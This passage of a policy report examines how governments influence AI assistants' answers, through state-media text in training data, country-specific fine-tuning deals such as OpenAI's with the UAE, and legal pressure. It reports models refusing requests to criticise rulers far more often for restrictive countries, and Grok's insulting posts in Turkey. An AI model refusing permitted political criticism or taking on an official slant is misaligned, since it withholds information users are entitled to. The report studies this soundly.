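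These percentages measure how often the Chinese answer was more favourable, not by how much. A model could score 88% with answers that differ only slightly in tone.

Researchers' questions can differ from those that ordinary people ask, so Waight and colleagues repeated the test with real users' questions. They chose questions that mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party, 822 from a public collection of ChatGPT conversations and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer websites. They again found a gap between the languages.

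The study also found that half of Chinese-language users' political requests to ChatGPT were for help producing text, such as school essays or work documents. Another 30% were for information or opinions, and 18% were for proofreading, translation or summaries. An essay that repeats the official line may later appear online, where other models can learn from it.

States can still influence a model more by controlling its developer than by shaping the text it learns from. When the researchers compared DeepSeek's R1 with GPT-4o, R1's answer was more favourable to China on 99% of the questions, in both English and Chinese. This fits Pan and Xu's finding that companies' choices explain refusals better than the language of the question does.

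### From China to 37 other countries

China publishes so much, and controls it so tightly, that it could be a special case. Waight and colleagues therefore studied 37 countries where at least 70% of the world's speakers of the official language live, which gives one government the main influence over text in that language. They asked two GPT and two Claude models roughly 134 questions about each country's leaders, institutions and political system, in both the national language and English. They compared the results with Reporters Without Borders' annual press freedom scores.

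The less free a country's press, the more often the answer in its national language was the one that favoured its rulers. In the countries with the freest press, the Claude models showed almost no difference between languages, and the GPT models tended to be slightly more critical in the national language.

Peer review took almost a year and a half, so all the models in the published paper were out of date when it appeared. Waight and colleagues repeated their analyses with newer models, including an audit of GPT-5.5 across 38 countries, and found the same pattern. They put these results on a public website alongside the originals.

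Russia is not among the original 37 countries, so the evidence about the Russian language is less direct. The 70% rule also excludes every Arabic-speaking state, because Arabic speakers are spread over more than twenty countries. Saudi Arabia can censor its own newspapers, but it cannot stop Egyptians, Lebanese and exiles in London from writing about the country in Arabic.

### What the six studies establish

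Only the Llama 2 experiment changed the training text and observed the effect on the model's answers. The other studies show either that the conditions for such an effect exist or that commercial models behave as they would if it were real.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Matching pages in CulturaX | Official wording is common in a public training dataset, above all on politics | Whether companies removed it before training |
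| Memorised phrases | Commercial models had read official wording | How much they had read, and whether it affected their answers |
| Llama 2 experiment | Causal: scripted news made a model's answers more favourable to Beijing | How large the effect is in ordinary commercial training |
| Audits in Chinese and English | Causal for language: changing only the language changed the answer | Whether state media explain the difference |
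| Comparison of 37 countries | Correlational: less press freedom goes with more favourable answers | Whether something else about these countries explains it |

The comparison of countries counts against the explanation that people who write in Chinese think better of China than people who write in English do, regardless of propaganda. Danes and Japanese presumably also write about their own countries with some affection, yet models do not describe the governments of countries with a free press noticeably more favourably when they answer in the national language.

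Another objection is that many countries with little press freedom also have few web pages, so models may handle their languages poorly. The researchers included only languages that the models could write reasonably well. They also replaced English with Spanish or Chinese as the comparison language, tried other measures of press freedom, and asked about the United States and China in all the languages to check that the models were not just more positive in some of them. The pattern largely held. They accept that no single study is decisive but argue that state control of the media best explains the results of all six studies. They seem right that the influence exists, but its size in commercial models is still unknown, and none of the studies measured whether the answers changed what users believed.

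Waight and colleagues think the influence so far has been "indirect and unintentional". Chinese officials scripted those newspaper articles for Chinese readers, mostly before ChatGPT existed. In Good Authority, they say they have no evidence that governments were trying to influence models, but every reason to expect them to try.

The researchers expect an institution to have the most influence when it publishes a large amount on its subject, repeats key ideas in consistent wording, and writes in a language that is rare in the training data and that few people use outside the country. Institutions in countries without propaganda departments can also meet these conditions. The researchers found signs of the same effect in models' answers about childhood vaccines, where official schedules differ between countries.

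Developers could hide the gap between languages, for example by translating each question into English before the model answers it. But the state's text would remain in the training data.

### Why the share of political text matters most

A model that answers a question about politics relies mainly on what it learned from pages about politics, so official wording can influence its answers even though it appears on only 1.64% of Chinese pages. A simplified example, with proportions from *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data*, illustrates this.

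Imagine a training set of one million Chinese pages, of which 16,400 contain official wording. Suppose that 5,000 of the million discuss the Central Committee's plenums, and that 1,200 of these contain official wording. Then:

share of all pages = 16,400 ÷ 1,000,000 = 1.64%

share of pages about plenums = 1,200 ÷ 5,000 = 24%

When someone asks about a plenum, the answer draws on text in which the state's share is almost 15 times its share of the whole corpus.

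The state can also raise that share by adding or removing relatively few pages. If it publishes 2,600 more pages about plenums, its share of the topic becomes 3,800 ÷ 7,600, or 50%, while its share of all pages rises only from 1.64% to 1.9%. If it instead removes 2,600 of the 3,800 other pages before anyone copies them, its share of the topic also becomes 50% (1,200 ÷ 2,400). Its share of all pages stays at 1.64%, so a developer who checked only that figure would not notice the change.

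Real models do not weigh pages this neatly. Developers filter and deduplicate what they collect, models carry over some knowledge from English, and post-training can change the tone of the answers. Deletion also works only if it happens early, because archives such as Common Crawl keep copies of deleted pages. But the arithmetic shows why a government with a small part of the web can have a large part of the text about its own leaders, and why obscure subjects are the easiest to dominate. If only 50 pages discuss a local scandal, a single press office can publish more than that in an afternoon.

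### China's open supply of data

China has begun to supply training data deliberately. It offers datasets openly and invites developers to use them, whereas Russia's Pravda network publishes pro-Kremlin articles in bulk for web crawlers to find.

The main policy is a national plan for "high-quality" industrial datasets, which the National Data Administration issued on 3 June 2026 and published five days later. According to Hoffman's *Databases Centralized for AI Development* (2026), it covers 19 sectors, from healthcare and farming to public security, and five newer fields such as self-driving cars. *National Data Administration Launches Six Major Actions* (People's Posts and Telecommunications News, 2026) gives the deadline as the end of 2028 and lists six actions, none of which is about propaganda. They include expanding the supply of data, improving its labelling and creating a market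 in which companies pay for it.

Chinese technical standards from August 2025 include a political requirement in their definition of a high-quality dataset. It must have a "correct" viewpoint, as well as large scale, robust security, good results and wide application. The standards also prohibit content that violates the socialist core values, which Chinese assistants must already uphold. These rules will rarely affect a dataset on hospital management, but a general collection of history and current affairs would have to leave out a great deal.

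The April draft of the National Data Administration's *Implementation Plan for the Initiative to Promote the Construction of High-Quality Industrial Datasets* (2026) gives little space to foreign policy. One sentence encourages Chinese organisations to take part in "the global data ecosystem", and another encourages intermediaries and public-interest bodies to offer basic datasets as public goods. Pierson and Wang read the plan as a call to share China's datasets worldwide, which goes further than the draft's wording. But in July, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, China pledged to share data with dozens of developing countries to help them build their own AI systems.

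Some of this data is already available. The largest collection is WanJuan, which the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory created to be in line with "mainstream Chinese values", according to Pierson and Wang. It covers history, law, current events, medicine, literature and sport, and comes in Chinese, Arabic, Korean, Russian, Thai and Vietnamese. Developers can download Chinese datasets like this for free from GitHub and from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets.

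Other official bodies are also assembling text. In September 2026, the Cyber Security Association of China released the fourth version of its Chinese Internet Basic Corpus, which is 120 gigabytes, according to 钛媒体's *中文互联网基础语料4.0发布，数据量120GB* (2026). The association plans to keep expanding the corpus with China's national internet emergency centre. In June, People's Daily Online reported on a meeting of an alliance that promotes a corpus of "mainstream values" (*主流价值语料生态联盟召开工作会*, 2026).

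Chinese models may become another source of training text for foreign models. In distillation, a developer trains one model on another's answers, and the new model can pick up any political habits in them. This happened with smaller models that learned from DeepSeek's R1. China's commerce ministry said in July that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026). The ministry had a motive to say so, since American companies accuse their Chinese rivals of the same practice. If the claim is true, Beijing's post-training rules for domestic developers could affect some foreign models too.

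### Economic and political motives

China has good commercial reasons to want more data. Chinese accounts for only 1.3% of the content on the web, compared with almost half for English, according to The Next Web's *China’s new AI bottleneck isn’t chips* (2026). The large platforms WeChat and Douyin do not share their data with outside developers. Some publishers have begun to resist the use of their books for AI training. Huaxia Publishing House printed a warning in a new translation that forbids training AI on it.

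Government departments and companies also keep their data to themselves. Xiaomeng Lu, a director at the consultancy Eurasia Group, told Pierson and Wang that removing these domestic obstacles is China's top priority. She says the data shortage is one reason Chinese companies rely so heavily on distillation. American export controls strengthen the case by limiting China's access to advanced chips. *Why data may become China's most durable advantage in the AI race* (Chen, 2026) cites analysts who describe language data as a "more winnable" contest.

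The shortage of accessible Chinese text may even increase the state's influence abroad. When private platforms and publishers restrict access to their content, a larger share of the Chinese text that foreign developers can collect comes from government sites and state media. Government and court websites alone already account for 1.65% of the Chinese pages in CulturaX, about the same as the share of all pages that matched state-coordinated media.

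Political motives are also easy to find. In 2023, researchers at the Beijing Institute of Technology tested ChatGPT in Chinese. They complained about factual errors, such as its description of the basketball player Yao Ming as the first Chinese woman to play professionally in the United States, but also about its "biased commentary about China" and its failure to refuse political questions. Chen reports that Beijing increasingly regards language resources as strategic infrastructure, for its cultural influence as well as its AI industry. On 5 July 2026 the party newspaper *Guangming Daily* devoted a whole page to the subject.

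Economic motives explain most of the dataset plan, since a government that wanted only to spread propaganda would have little use for data on robots and weather forecasting. Economic motives explain WanJuan less well. A country short of Chinese text gains nothing directly by giving a large collection of it away, and Arabic or Thai text does little to fill gaps in Chinese. Free data can still pay off commercially by drawing foreign developers towards Chinese models and cloud services. Kenton Thibaut of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, sees both economic and political motives, and told Pierson and Wang that Beijing's overarching aim is "to make the world safer for the party".

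The "correct" viewpoint comes with the data whichever motive is stronger, so the effect on users depends more on who trains on it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have their own huge collections and little need for WanJuan. A small company that wants a good Thai or Arabic assistant has more reason to download it, and would probably use it to adapt an existing open-weight model. The Llama 2 experiment is very different from how the largest companies train, but it is quite close to this case. The small company would also start from a model trained on little text in the language and add new documents at the end of training, when they have the most influence.

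## The case that states will strike deals with foreign developers

China can influence what foreign models learn because it governs most of the people who write in Chinese. Most authoritarian states lack that advantage, and most could not build an assistant as capable as ChatGPT, but they can buy one and ask the seller to adapt it.

Authoritarian states and foreign developers each have something the other needs. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) points out that only a small number of countries can develop the most capable models. Developers spend enormous sums on data centres and need investors, electricity and customers. A government with oil revenue can invest billions, and if it also controls the power supply and building permits, it can get a data centre built quickly. Because it runs the schools and ministries, it can sign up hundreds of thousands of users with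 one contract. In exchange, it can ask for an assistant that speaks the local dialect and avoids what its rulers dislike.

The main weakness of domestic assistants is that people may prefer a better foreign one, as many Russians apparently do. A deal avoids this problem, as well as the anger and the rush to VPNs that can follow when a government blocks a popular service.

### What the UAE and OpenAI exchanged

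The best-documented deals are between OpenAI and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), a federation of seven monarchies. Freedom House ranks the country among the worst for political rights and civil liberties, according to Computer Weekly. OpenAI's main partner there is the AI company G42. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the president's brother and national security adviser, and he runs the country's largest sovereign wealth fund.

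In May 2025 OpenAI and G42 announced Stargate UAE, a computing cluster in Abu Dhabi that will draw one gigawatt of power, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. It is the first phase of a planned five-gigawatt campus. The UAE also promised to invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE*. The American government was closely involved. The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for advanced chips, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

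Emirati money also goes directly into OpenAI. MGX, a G42-backed investment company, bought shares in October 2025 at a $500 billion valuation. A year later, funds in the region were reportedly discussing a further financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*).

OpenAI also announced that the UAE would be the first country to "enable ChatGPT nationwide". The company clarified that this meant access, not free subscriptions for everyone, The Jerusalem Post reported. In May 2026, Malta, a democracy, became the first country to offer the paid version to all its citizens.

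War has since made the UAE a riskier place to build. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. Iran's attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE in March, and in April its armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target. Sources told Reuters that by September officials were planning to spread most of the campus across several sites and put some of it underground. G42 said work was progressing as planned. The partnership has continued, and OpenAI signed new agreements in Abu Dhabi in November.

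### The ChatGPT that Semafor described

On 6 February 2026 the news site Semafor reported that OpenAI was working with G42 on a ChatGPT for the UAE (Albergotti 2026, *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*). The article's claims come from several sources, and the most striking claim has the weakest support.

| Claim | Source |
|---|---|
| OpenAI is adapting a version of ChatGPT for use by the UAE's government | OpenAI officials |
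| The version will accommodate the country's political outlook and speech restrictions | Unnamed people familiar with the matter |
| The UAE hopes the chatbot will take a political line consistent with the monarchy's | One unnamed person who worked on the project |

The last claim is about what the customer wanted, so even if accurate, it would not show that OpenAI agreed. Albergotti also wrote that the two sides were still working out the details and that the finished version "may" restrict some content. OpenAI would continue to offer the global ChatGPT in the UAE, adjusting it where Emirati law bans certain content and telling users when it did.

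It is not clear what became of the project. On 2 November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Abu Dhabi's crown prince, and Emirati organisations signed four agreements with the company. The state news agency's account, *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* (Gulf News, 2026), mentions neither a specially adapted ChatGPT nor any rules about content. One agreement covers the national oil company, another covers investment analysis, and a third uses OpenAI's models to help officials check permit applications against regulations, starting with food imports. *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times* (Essaid, 2026) reports that, according to a senior Abu Dhabi official, the partnership began early in 2026. That fits the date of Semafor's article, but the government may have started several projects then.

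The fourth agreement matters most for information control. For five years, OpenAI and a G42 subsidiary called Inception42 will promote the use of OpenAI's models in the UAE's government, businesses and education. If the UAE still wants an assistant that follows an official line, this agreement would give it a way to reach civil servants and students.

Some of these organisations can now have their requests processed on computers inside the country, which keeps prompts and answers in the UAE, according to tbreak's *OpenAI UAE inference residency is live*. Local processing doesn't in itself let officials read the conversations, but it puts the machines within reach of Emirati courts and police. When tbreak described the service, it also limited users to GPT-5.2, although OpenAI had already released the newer GPT-5.6 models.

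### How a developer adapts a model to one country

According to Albergotti, OpenAI adapts ChatGPT to a country by adding new layers to the finished model through post-training. The training examples might be questions paired with good answers in Gulf Arabic. In Estonia, OpenAI is localising ChatGPT to fit the national school curriculum.

One common technique, low-rank adaptation, shows why this is cheap. Much of a model consists of large grids of numbers. The developer leaves each original grid unchanged and trains two thin ones, whose product it adds to the original:

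adapted grid = original grid + (first thin grid × second thin grid)

If the original grid has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, it contains 100 million numbers. Thin grids of 10,000 by 16 and 16 by 10,000 together contain 320,000, about 0.3% as many. The developer can keep one main model and store a small set of additions for each country.

Such training can teach a model a dialect that was rare in its original training text. It can also change which questions the model refuses, what it mentions first and how warmly it describes a ruler. As with Chinese models, persistent users may get around this training, but civil servants have little reason to try and could lose their jobs if they did.

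A developer can also give the model standing instructions that apply to every conversation. A government that rents access to a model can write these instructions itself and add its own search restrictions and output filter, without asking the developer to change the model.

### Where OpenAI's limits apply

On the day Semafor's article appeared, OpenAI published its policy on localisation, or adapting an assistant to one country's language, law and norms. Wherever people use OpenAI's models, the policy prohibits persecution, mass surveillance, large-scale manipulation and uses that erode participation in civic life.

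OpenAI makes stronger promises about products it offers directly to consumers, such as the ordinary ChatGPT. In these products, localisation may change the language or tone but not the substance or balance of the facts. If the law requires ChatGPT to omit something, the user must be told in each affected answer what kind of information is missing and why.

Suppose Emirati law required OpenAI to leave out criticism of the trial of Ahmed Mansoor, a human rights activist whom the UAE has imprisoned since 2017. If someone in Dubai asked the ordinary ChatGPT about him, its answer could omit the criticism but would have to include a notice that the law required this. Google's censored Chinese search engine showed similar notices. Such notices make censorship less useful to a government, because a reader who knows something is missing can look for it elsewhere.

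The promises are weaker for organisations. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public rules for its models, encourages companies that build products on those models, and organisations that manage ChatGPT accounts for their members, to follow the consumer principles, but doesn't require them to (OpenAI, 2025). It explains that the principles may not make sense in every case, and that people can always use the ordinary ChatGPT. Explicit instructions can also override the default of objectivity, according to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026). This is useful to someone who wants a tool for practising debates, but it would also allow a ministry to tell its assistant to present government policy favourably.

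| Version | Likely users | Must it disclose omissions? | What a government could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ChatGPT | The general public | Yes | Language and tone; content that its law bans |
| ChatGPT accounts run by a school or ministry | Students and civil servants | Encouraged, not required | Potentially also the balance of the answers, through the organisation's instructions |
| A government's own assistant, built on OpenAI's models | Civil servants, or citizens using a public service | Encouraged, not required | Potentially also the balance of the answers, the sources and the filter |

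OpenAI could therefore build the assistant that Semafor's source described without breaking its promises about ordinary ChatGPT. The general ban on manipulation might still rule it out, but OpenAI would have to decide when a favourable description of a monarchy becomes manipulation. The promises would also be harder to check, because outside researchers could not test an assistant open only to Emirati officials the way Pan and Xu tested DeepSeek, which anyone can use.

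The assistant's effect on public opinion would depend mainly on who uses it. An official slant would change little for civil servants drafting letters, who already have to follow government policy. Citizens asking about their rights would be more exposed. Abu Dhabi has an AI-based app for public services, TAMM, and ministers from other governments visit because they want to copy it, according to Axios' *UAE's big bet on AI* (2026). If a government put an assistant adapted in its favour into an app like that, people would use it while renewing a licence or booking a doctor, and many would have no reason to compare its answers with another assistant's.

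### Deals by other developers

Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024. To satisfy Microsoft, the Emirati side cut its ties with the Chinese equipment maker Huawei, according to Computer Weekly. The American government later obtained a similar condition in the Stargate deal. In both cases, the publicly reported demands on the UAE concerned Chinese technology, not what people could ask or read.

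In November 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI announced that it would build a large data centre in Saudi Arabia and make its assistant, Grok, available across the country. Its partner, Humain, is an AI company owned by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund. Humain also has its own Arabic assistant, so Saudi Arabia is pursuing a domestic assistant and a foreign deal at the same time. In late 2025 Kazakhstan made a deal with OpenAI to provide ChatGPT accounts for 165,000 teachers. OpenAI only encourages disclosure for accounts of this kind.

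Announcements of such deals focus on investment and user numbers, so outsiders have to infer any terms about content from the assistants' answers. In the Oversight Board's test, Grok 4 Fast refused no requests for criticism, even of the Saudi crown prince, so the Saudi deal had evidently not led to worldwide restrictions on criticizing him. But the testers were in Australia, and xAI could restrict Grok in Saudi Arabia alone.

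The evidence for this kind of deal is uneven. Several authoritarian governments have bought access to foreign assistants, and at least one developer has confirmed that it was adapting a model for such a government. But the claim that a government wanted the model to follow a political line comes from one unnamed person, and no published contract includes such a requirement.

### The critics and the developers' reply

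OpenAI presents these partnerships as a way to spread "democratic AI". Its programme for governments, OpenAI for Countries, offers citizens a customised ChatGPT, and partner countries invest in Stargate. OpenAI (2025) launched the programme as an alternative to authoritarian AI, which it said rulers would use "to consolidate power". The Preamble's *The Myth of “Democratic AI”* argues that this description doesn't fit a partnership with a monarchy. Executives on the Stargate project said that customising ChatGPT for the UAE meant collecting Arabic text while excluding "culturally or religiously sensitive" material. A government can apply that phrase to almost any writing about religious minorities or the rights of women.

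Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American campaign group, accepts that AI in people's own languages has real value, but she worries about how a company will protect users' rights when its partner is the government making the demands. Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objects to treating a government as if it spoke for its citizens. She thinks that customising AI for a government that denies free expression helps that government consolidate control.

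OpenAI replies that governments will adopt AI anyway. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, argued that the world would have to choose between democratic and autocratic AI, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Launches Global Initiative to Spread 'Democratic AI' Infrastructure*. If American companies refused, governments could turn to Chinese models, which already leave out what Beijing censors. An adapted ChatGPT might be more open than those models, especially if the ordinary version stayed available too.

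That reply is strongest for a government that would otherwise choose a Chinese assistant. It is weaker for the UAE, which had already agreed to cut its AI ties with China when OpenAI began work on the special version. If OpenAI had refused, the government could still have used the ordinary ChatGPT or adapted an Emirati model. In a comment on Semafor's article, the blogger Issandr Amrani (2026) asked why the UAE was not relying on its own models, even if they were less advanced. G42 has other options too. In July 2026 it joined an alliance that Nvidia founded to promote secure open models (Combs, 2026, *UAE's G42 joins Open Secure AI Alliance started by Nvidia*). A refusal would not have stopped the UAE from having an assistant with an official line, but the assistant would probably have been worse, and fewer people would have used it.

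OpenAI could also argue that a partner has influence that an outsider lacks, since a partner can insist on disclosure notices and withdraw if the government rejects them. OpenAI's principles for national security work allow for partners that "may not fit neatly within a democracy-based framework", though the principles do not cover an ordinary assistant for ministries. OpenAI says that strategic interests alone should not decide whether it works with such partners, and that it may suspend or end a partnership.

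However, the closer the partnership, the more a developer loses by leaving. Google and LinkedIn lost users and revenue when they gave up their censored Chinese services. If OpenAI left the UAE, it could lose customers and access to one of its largest planned data centres, and damage its relations with an investor. The UAE would also lose out, because it has few other sources of such capable models. OpenAI therefore has some power to resist a demand that its models follow a political line, but it is probably most willing to do so for ordinary ChatGPT, where it has made public promises and users can see whether it keeps them.

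## The case that states will use law and market access against foreign developers

The UAE could offer OpenAI money, electricity and land. A government with none of these can still threaten to block a developer's assistant, fine the company, require it to store data locally or prosecute its employees in the country.

The governments of Turkey, Russia and Vietnam won concessions from technology companies by threatening legal action or loss of market access. None of them had to build a rival product or understand the companies' software.

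An AI developer also has a weaker defence than a social network. Facebook could reply that a user had written the offending post, and many countries' laws protect platforms from liability for what users write. The developer of an assistant built the system that wrote the answer, so a prosecutor can blame the company directly. Complying is also easy, because a developer can add an output filter for one country in hours and leave the product unchanged elsewhere. OpenAI's localisation policy already allows the ordinary ChatGPT to omit what a country's law forbids, as long as it tells the user about the omission.

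A state's leverage through law and market access depends on the foreign developer having something to lose in the country. Russia's attempt to regulate foreign assistants shows the limits of that leverage when the developer doesn't.

### Russia's March draft and July law

Russia's digital ministry published a draft law on AI on 18 March 2026 and took comments until 15 April, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Digital Development opened consultation on draft Law*. The draft would have allowed the authorities to prohibit or restrict "cross-border" AI in cases set out in Russian law. Kirill Dyakov, a technology lawyer, told the state news agency RIA that this term covered any foreign model that sends users' data and conversations to a developer abroad, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. United24 Media's *Russia Proposes Restrictions on Foreign AI Models Like ChatGPT and Gemini*,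 a Ukrainian summary of Reuters' reporting, adds that the ministry presented the rules as protection against "covert manipulation and discriminatory algorithms".

The draft would also have required AI services with more than 500,000 users a day to keep Russian users' data in the country for three years, according to The Mainstream (2026). If a foreign developer complied, it would have been easier for the security services to get records of what Russians had asked. If it refused, the authorities could have banned or restricted its service, according to CoinGeek's *Russia safeguards data with ban on foreign AI tools*. The regulator could have done this without mentioning politics, as it did when it blocked LinkedIn in 2016.

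Dyakov expected Chinese open-weight models such as Qwen and DeepSeek to do better, because Russian organisations could run them on their own computers and no data would leave the country.

By June the government had changed course. Dmitry Grigorenko, the deputy prime minister in charge of the bill, said at the St Petersburg economic forum that the government was not considering any bans, including on foreign models. Ferra.ru reported that he wanted to stimulate demand for Russian products and that private companies could keep using whatever they liked. Later that month the government newspaper *Rossiyskaya Gazeta* described the final bill in a report that the trade publication ComNews reprinted. The bill had shrunk from 21 articles to 13, and its title now referred to supporting AI instead of regulating it. It no longer included the ban on cross-border AI or the duties on operators and owners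 of AI services, which probably included the storage rule.

| Subject | March draft | July law |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking foreign assistants | The authorities could prohibit or restrict them in cases set by law | No such power |
| Storing users' data in Russia | Three years, for services with over 500,000 daily users | Required only of "sovereign" and "national" models; the older law on personal data still applies to everyone |
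| Excluding foreign models from particular uses | Possible through the general power to restrict | The government can reserve some uses for Russian models, from March 2027 |

The law kept only an indirect power to exclude foreign models. *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma* (Thotahewage and Tarasenko, 2026) explains that the law does not prohibit these models, and that ministers can exclude them only by reserving particular uses, such as state information systems, for sovereign or national ones. In banking and finance, ministers need the central bank's agreement to do this, according to the legal news agency RAPSI, which also notes that the law creates no new offences or penalties. A civil servant may lose access to a foreign model at work, but the law does not stop the same person from using ChatGPT at home to ask about the war.

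The older law on personal data gives the regulator another way to act. Thotahewage and Tarasenko warn that a company that enters a Russian citizen's details into a foreign assistant may be transferring personal data abroad, which it must report to the regulator. Collecting those details first on the foreign service's own servers may also break the data-localisation law. Thotahewage and Tarasenko advise clients not to upload personal data to AI systems.

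Restrictions on foreign assistants could also return less visibly. www1.ru's *AI Law "Lost its Teeth"* (2026) reports that the government left the rules on cross-border models to later regulations, which do not need a vote in parliament. According to CNews, the digital ministry and industry representatives produced a package of documents in late November on regulating and developing large models.

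### A market that American developers had already given up

A threat to block ChatGPT or Claude in Russia would put little pressure on their developers, who do not officially serve the country. Ivan Kopylov of MWS AI, a Russian AI company, said in October that OpenAI and Anthropic forbade access from Russia and China but did not always enforce the ban strictly. He thought they might block Russians completely once they went public (Верпета, 2026, *В MWS AI допустили полную блокировку россиян в ChatGPT и Claude*).

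Anthropic soon tightened its ban, barring Russian companies from using Claude from 12 November wherever their employees were, according to Москва 24's *Нейросеть Claude не будет доступна для россиян с 12 ноября* (2026). CNews' *До 90% аккаунтов из России потеряли доступ к ИИ Claude* (2026) reports that up to 90% of accounts belonging to people in Russia had lost access by 1 December. That figure is a rough estimate by MWS AI, which relied on industry contacts, social media posts and a survey of paying users, and which benefits when Russians look for alternatives. The same article reports that interest in Chinese models is growing and that more than half of companies plan to use open models more by spring 2027.

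So Anthropic has done much of what the March draft would have allowed the Russian state to do. Fewer Russians use a foreign assistant that the state cannot control, and the users blame an American company. But the state has also lost the chance to bargain, because it has almost no revenue to take from Anthropic and no local employees to prosecute. Turkey, by contrast, could threaten Twitter's advertising revenue to make it obey.

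Russia can block a foreign assistant without a new law, using the equipment that network operators installed under the "sovereign internet" law. It may have done so in September 2026. The Moscow Times' *В России могли начать блокировку ChatGPT* (2026) reports that from 6 September people in 27 regions, including Moscow and St Petersburg, complained that they could not open ChatGPT. BFM.ru's *Сайт нейросети ChatGPT перестал открываться в России* (2026) reports that connections failed before reaching OpenAI's servers and that access returned a few hours later. This suggests a cause on the Russian side, such as a test of the blocking equipment, but a technical fault could have had the same effect.

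China also has little influence over American developers, since it blocks them and they refuse to serve it. Russia may have more influence over DeepSeek, which is available there and has described Russia's regime more frankly than GigaChat would. But Russia would be pressing a company from China, a country it depends on, and Russians could still download DeepSeek's older models.

Legal pressure therefore suits governments whose markets remain open to foreign assistants. Several of them have already objected to particular answers.

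### Governments that objected to an answer

In July 2025 Grok, xAI's assistant on the social network X, answered Turkish users with crude insults about President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, his late mother and Kemal Atatürk, the founder of the republic. A few days earlier xAI had told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Insulting the president is a crime in Turkey, punishable by up to four years in prison. On 9 July an Ankara court ordered about 50 of Grok's posts blocked, and prosecutors opened an investigation. It was the first time Turkey had restricted an AI assistant's output. The transport minister said the government could block Grok altogether if it had to.

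That week xAI said it was removing inappropriate posts and had taken steps to block hate speech before Grok posted it. The statement responded to Grok's recent antisemitic posts and did not mention Turkey. Musk said Grok had been too eager to please its users. The company was addressing a problem that embarrassed it everywhere, so the Turkish order may not have affected its response.

Turkey's method also depended on Grok replying publicly on X, which let the court block its posts one by one, as it would a person's. ChatGPT's answers appear in a private conversation, so a court has no public posts to block. A government that dislikes them has to either block the whole service or persuade the developer to change future answers.

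The government of India, a democracy, tried to persuade developers. In February 2024 a user asked Google's Gemini assistant whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. Gemini replied that people had accused him of pursuing policies that some experts called fascist. A junior technology minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, said the answer broke India's internet rules and its criminal law. Google said it had acted quickly to fix the problem, and that Gemini could be unreliable on politics and current events. On 1 March the ministry told companies to get government permission before releasing unreliable models in India, but it withdrew that demand two weeks later.

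Meanwhile, Google announced that Gemini would stop answering certain questions about India's coming general election. Google had said in December, before the dispute, that it would limit such answers ahead of elections in 2024, and it did the same in other countries. The minister's complaint probably made Google more cautious, even though India passed no law and issued no binding order, but nobody outside the company can say by how much.

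Other governments have acted against assistants for reasons besides criticism of their leaders. In 2023 data-protection law was enough to halt ChatGPT in Italy, a democracy. The Italian privacy regulator objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting the personal data it trained on, did not check users' ages and gave inaccurate information about people. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there and restored it about four weeks later, with clearer privacy notices and a way for users to keep their conversations out of training. In January 2026 Malaysia and Indonesia, which is also a democracy, blocked Grok because people were using it to make sexual images of real women. X restricted the image feature, and both countries restored access within weeks.

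These developers changed a product to keep or regain a market, and did so faster than most social media companies gave in to Turkey. But both cases concerned privacy or sexual abuse, issues on which a company that resists gets little public sympathy. A developer that defended an accurate answer about a ruler would have more support at home, and so more reason to resist.

Vietnam is an obvious place to look for a similar dispute over an AI assistant's answers, because its pressure on Facebook worked, but none is publicly known there.

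### How the Oversight Board tested ten models

Legal pressure might change what assistants say before any government complains. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (July 2026) is the best evidence so far on whether models treat rulers differently depending on their countries' speech laws.

Five of the ten jurisdictions the Board chose, Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey, actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities. The other five, Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States, have no such laws or rarely enforce them. In March 2026 the researchers put seven requests about each place to ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. In two requests, they asked for criticism, as a protest flyer and a satirical limerick. In three, they asked for a yes-or-no opinion, for example on whether the user should support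 the government. In the other two, they asked the model to justify or satirise violence.

The researchers tried each request with four targets: an office such as the presidency, the person who held it, a powerful institution and the government in general. They repeated every request five times because a model's answers can vary. They collected 13,524 of a possible 14,000 replies and lost the rest to technical failures. Software classified each reply as refusal or compliance, and its labels matched those of human reviewers on 97% of a separate sample.

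The requests were deliberately sent in English from Australia, through the interfaces that software developers use. An Australian user is not subject to Thai or Saudi law, so a developer could not defend a refusal as compliance with the user's local law. But the test does not show what users in Bangkok or Riyadh see.

Models refused 34% of requests for criticism of the restrictive places and 14% of those for criticism of the permissive ones. *Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026) highlights the 45% refusal rate for China. The gap was specific to criticism. Models refused 41% of requests for opinions about each group and almost all requests involving violence.

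After allowing for differences between models, places and targets, the Board also estimated that the odds of a refusal (refusals divided by compliant replies) were 8.6 times as high for restrictive places as for others (95% confidence interval 2.75 to 27.1). Because the sample included only ten places, the Board could be confident that a gap existed but not of how large it would be in other countries.

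The average hides large differences between models. These are the refusal rates for eight of the ten:

| Model | Developer | Permissive places | Restrictive places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | 16% | 59% |
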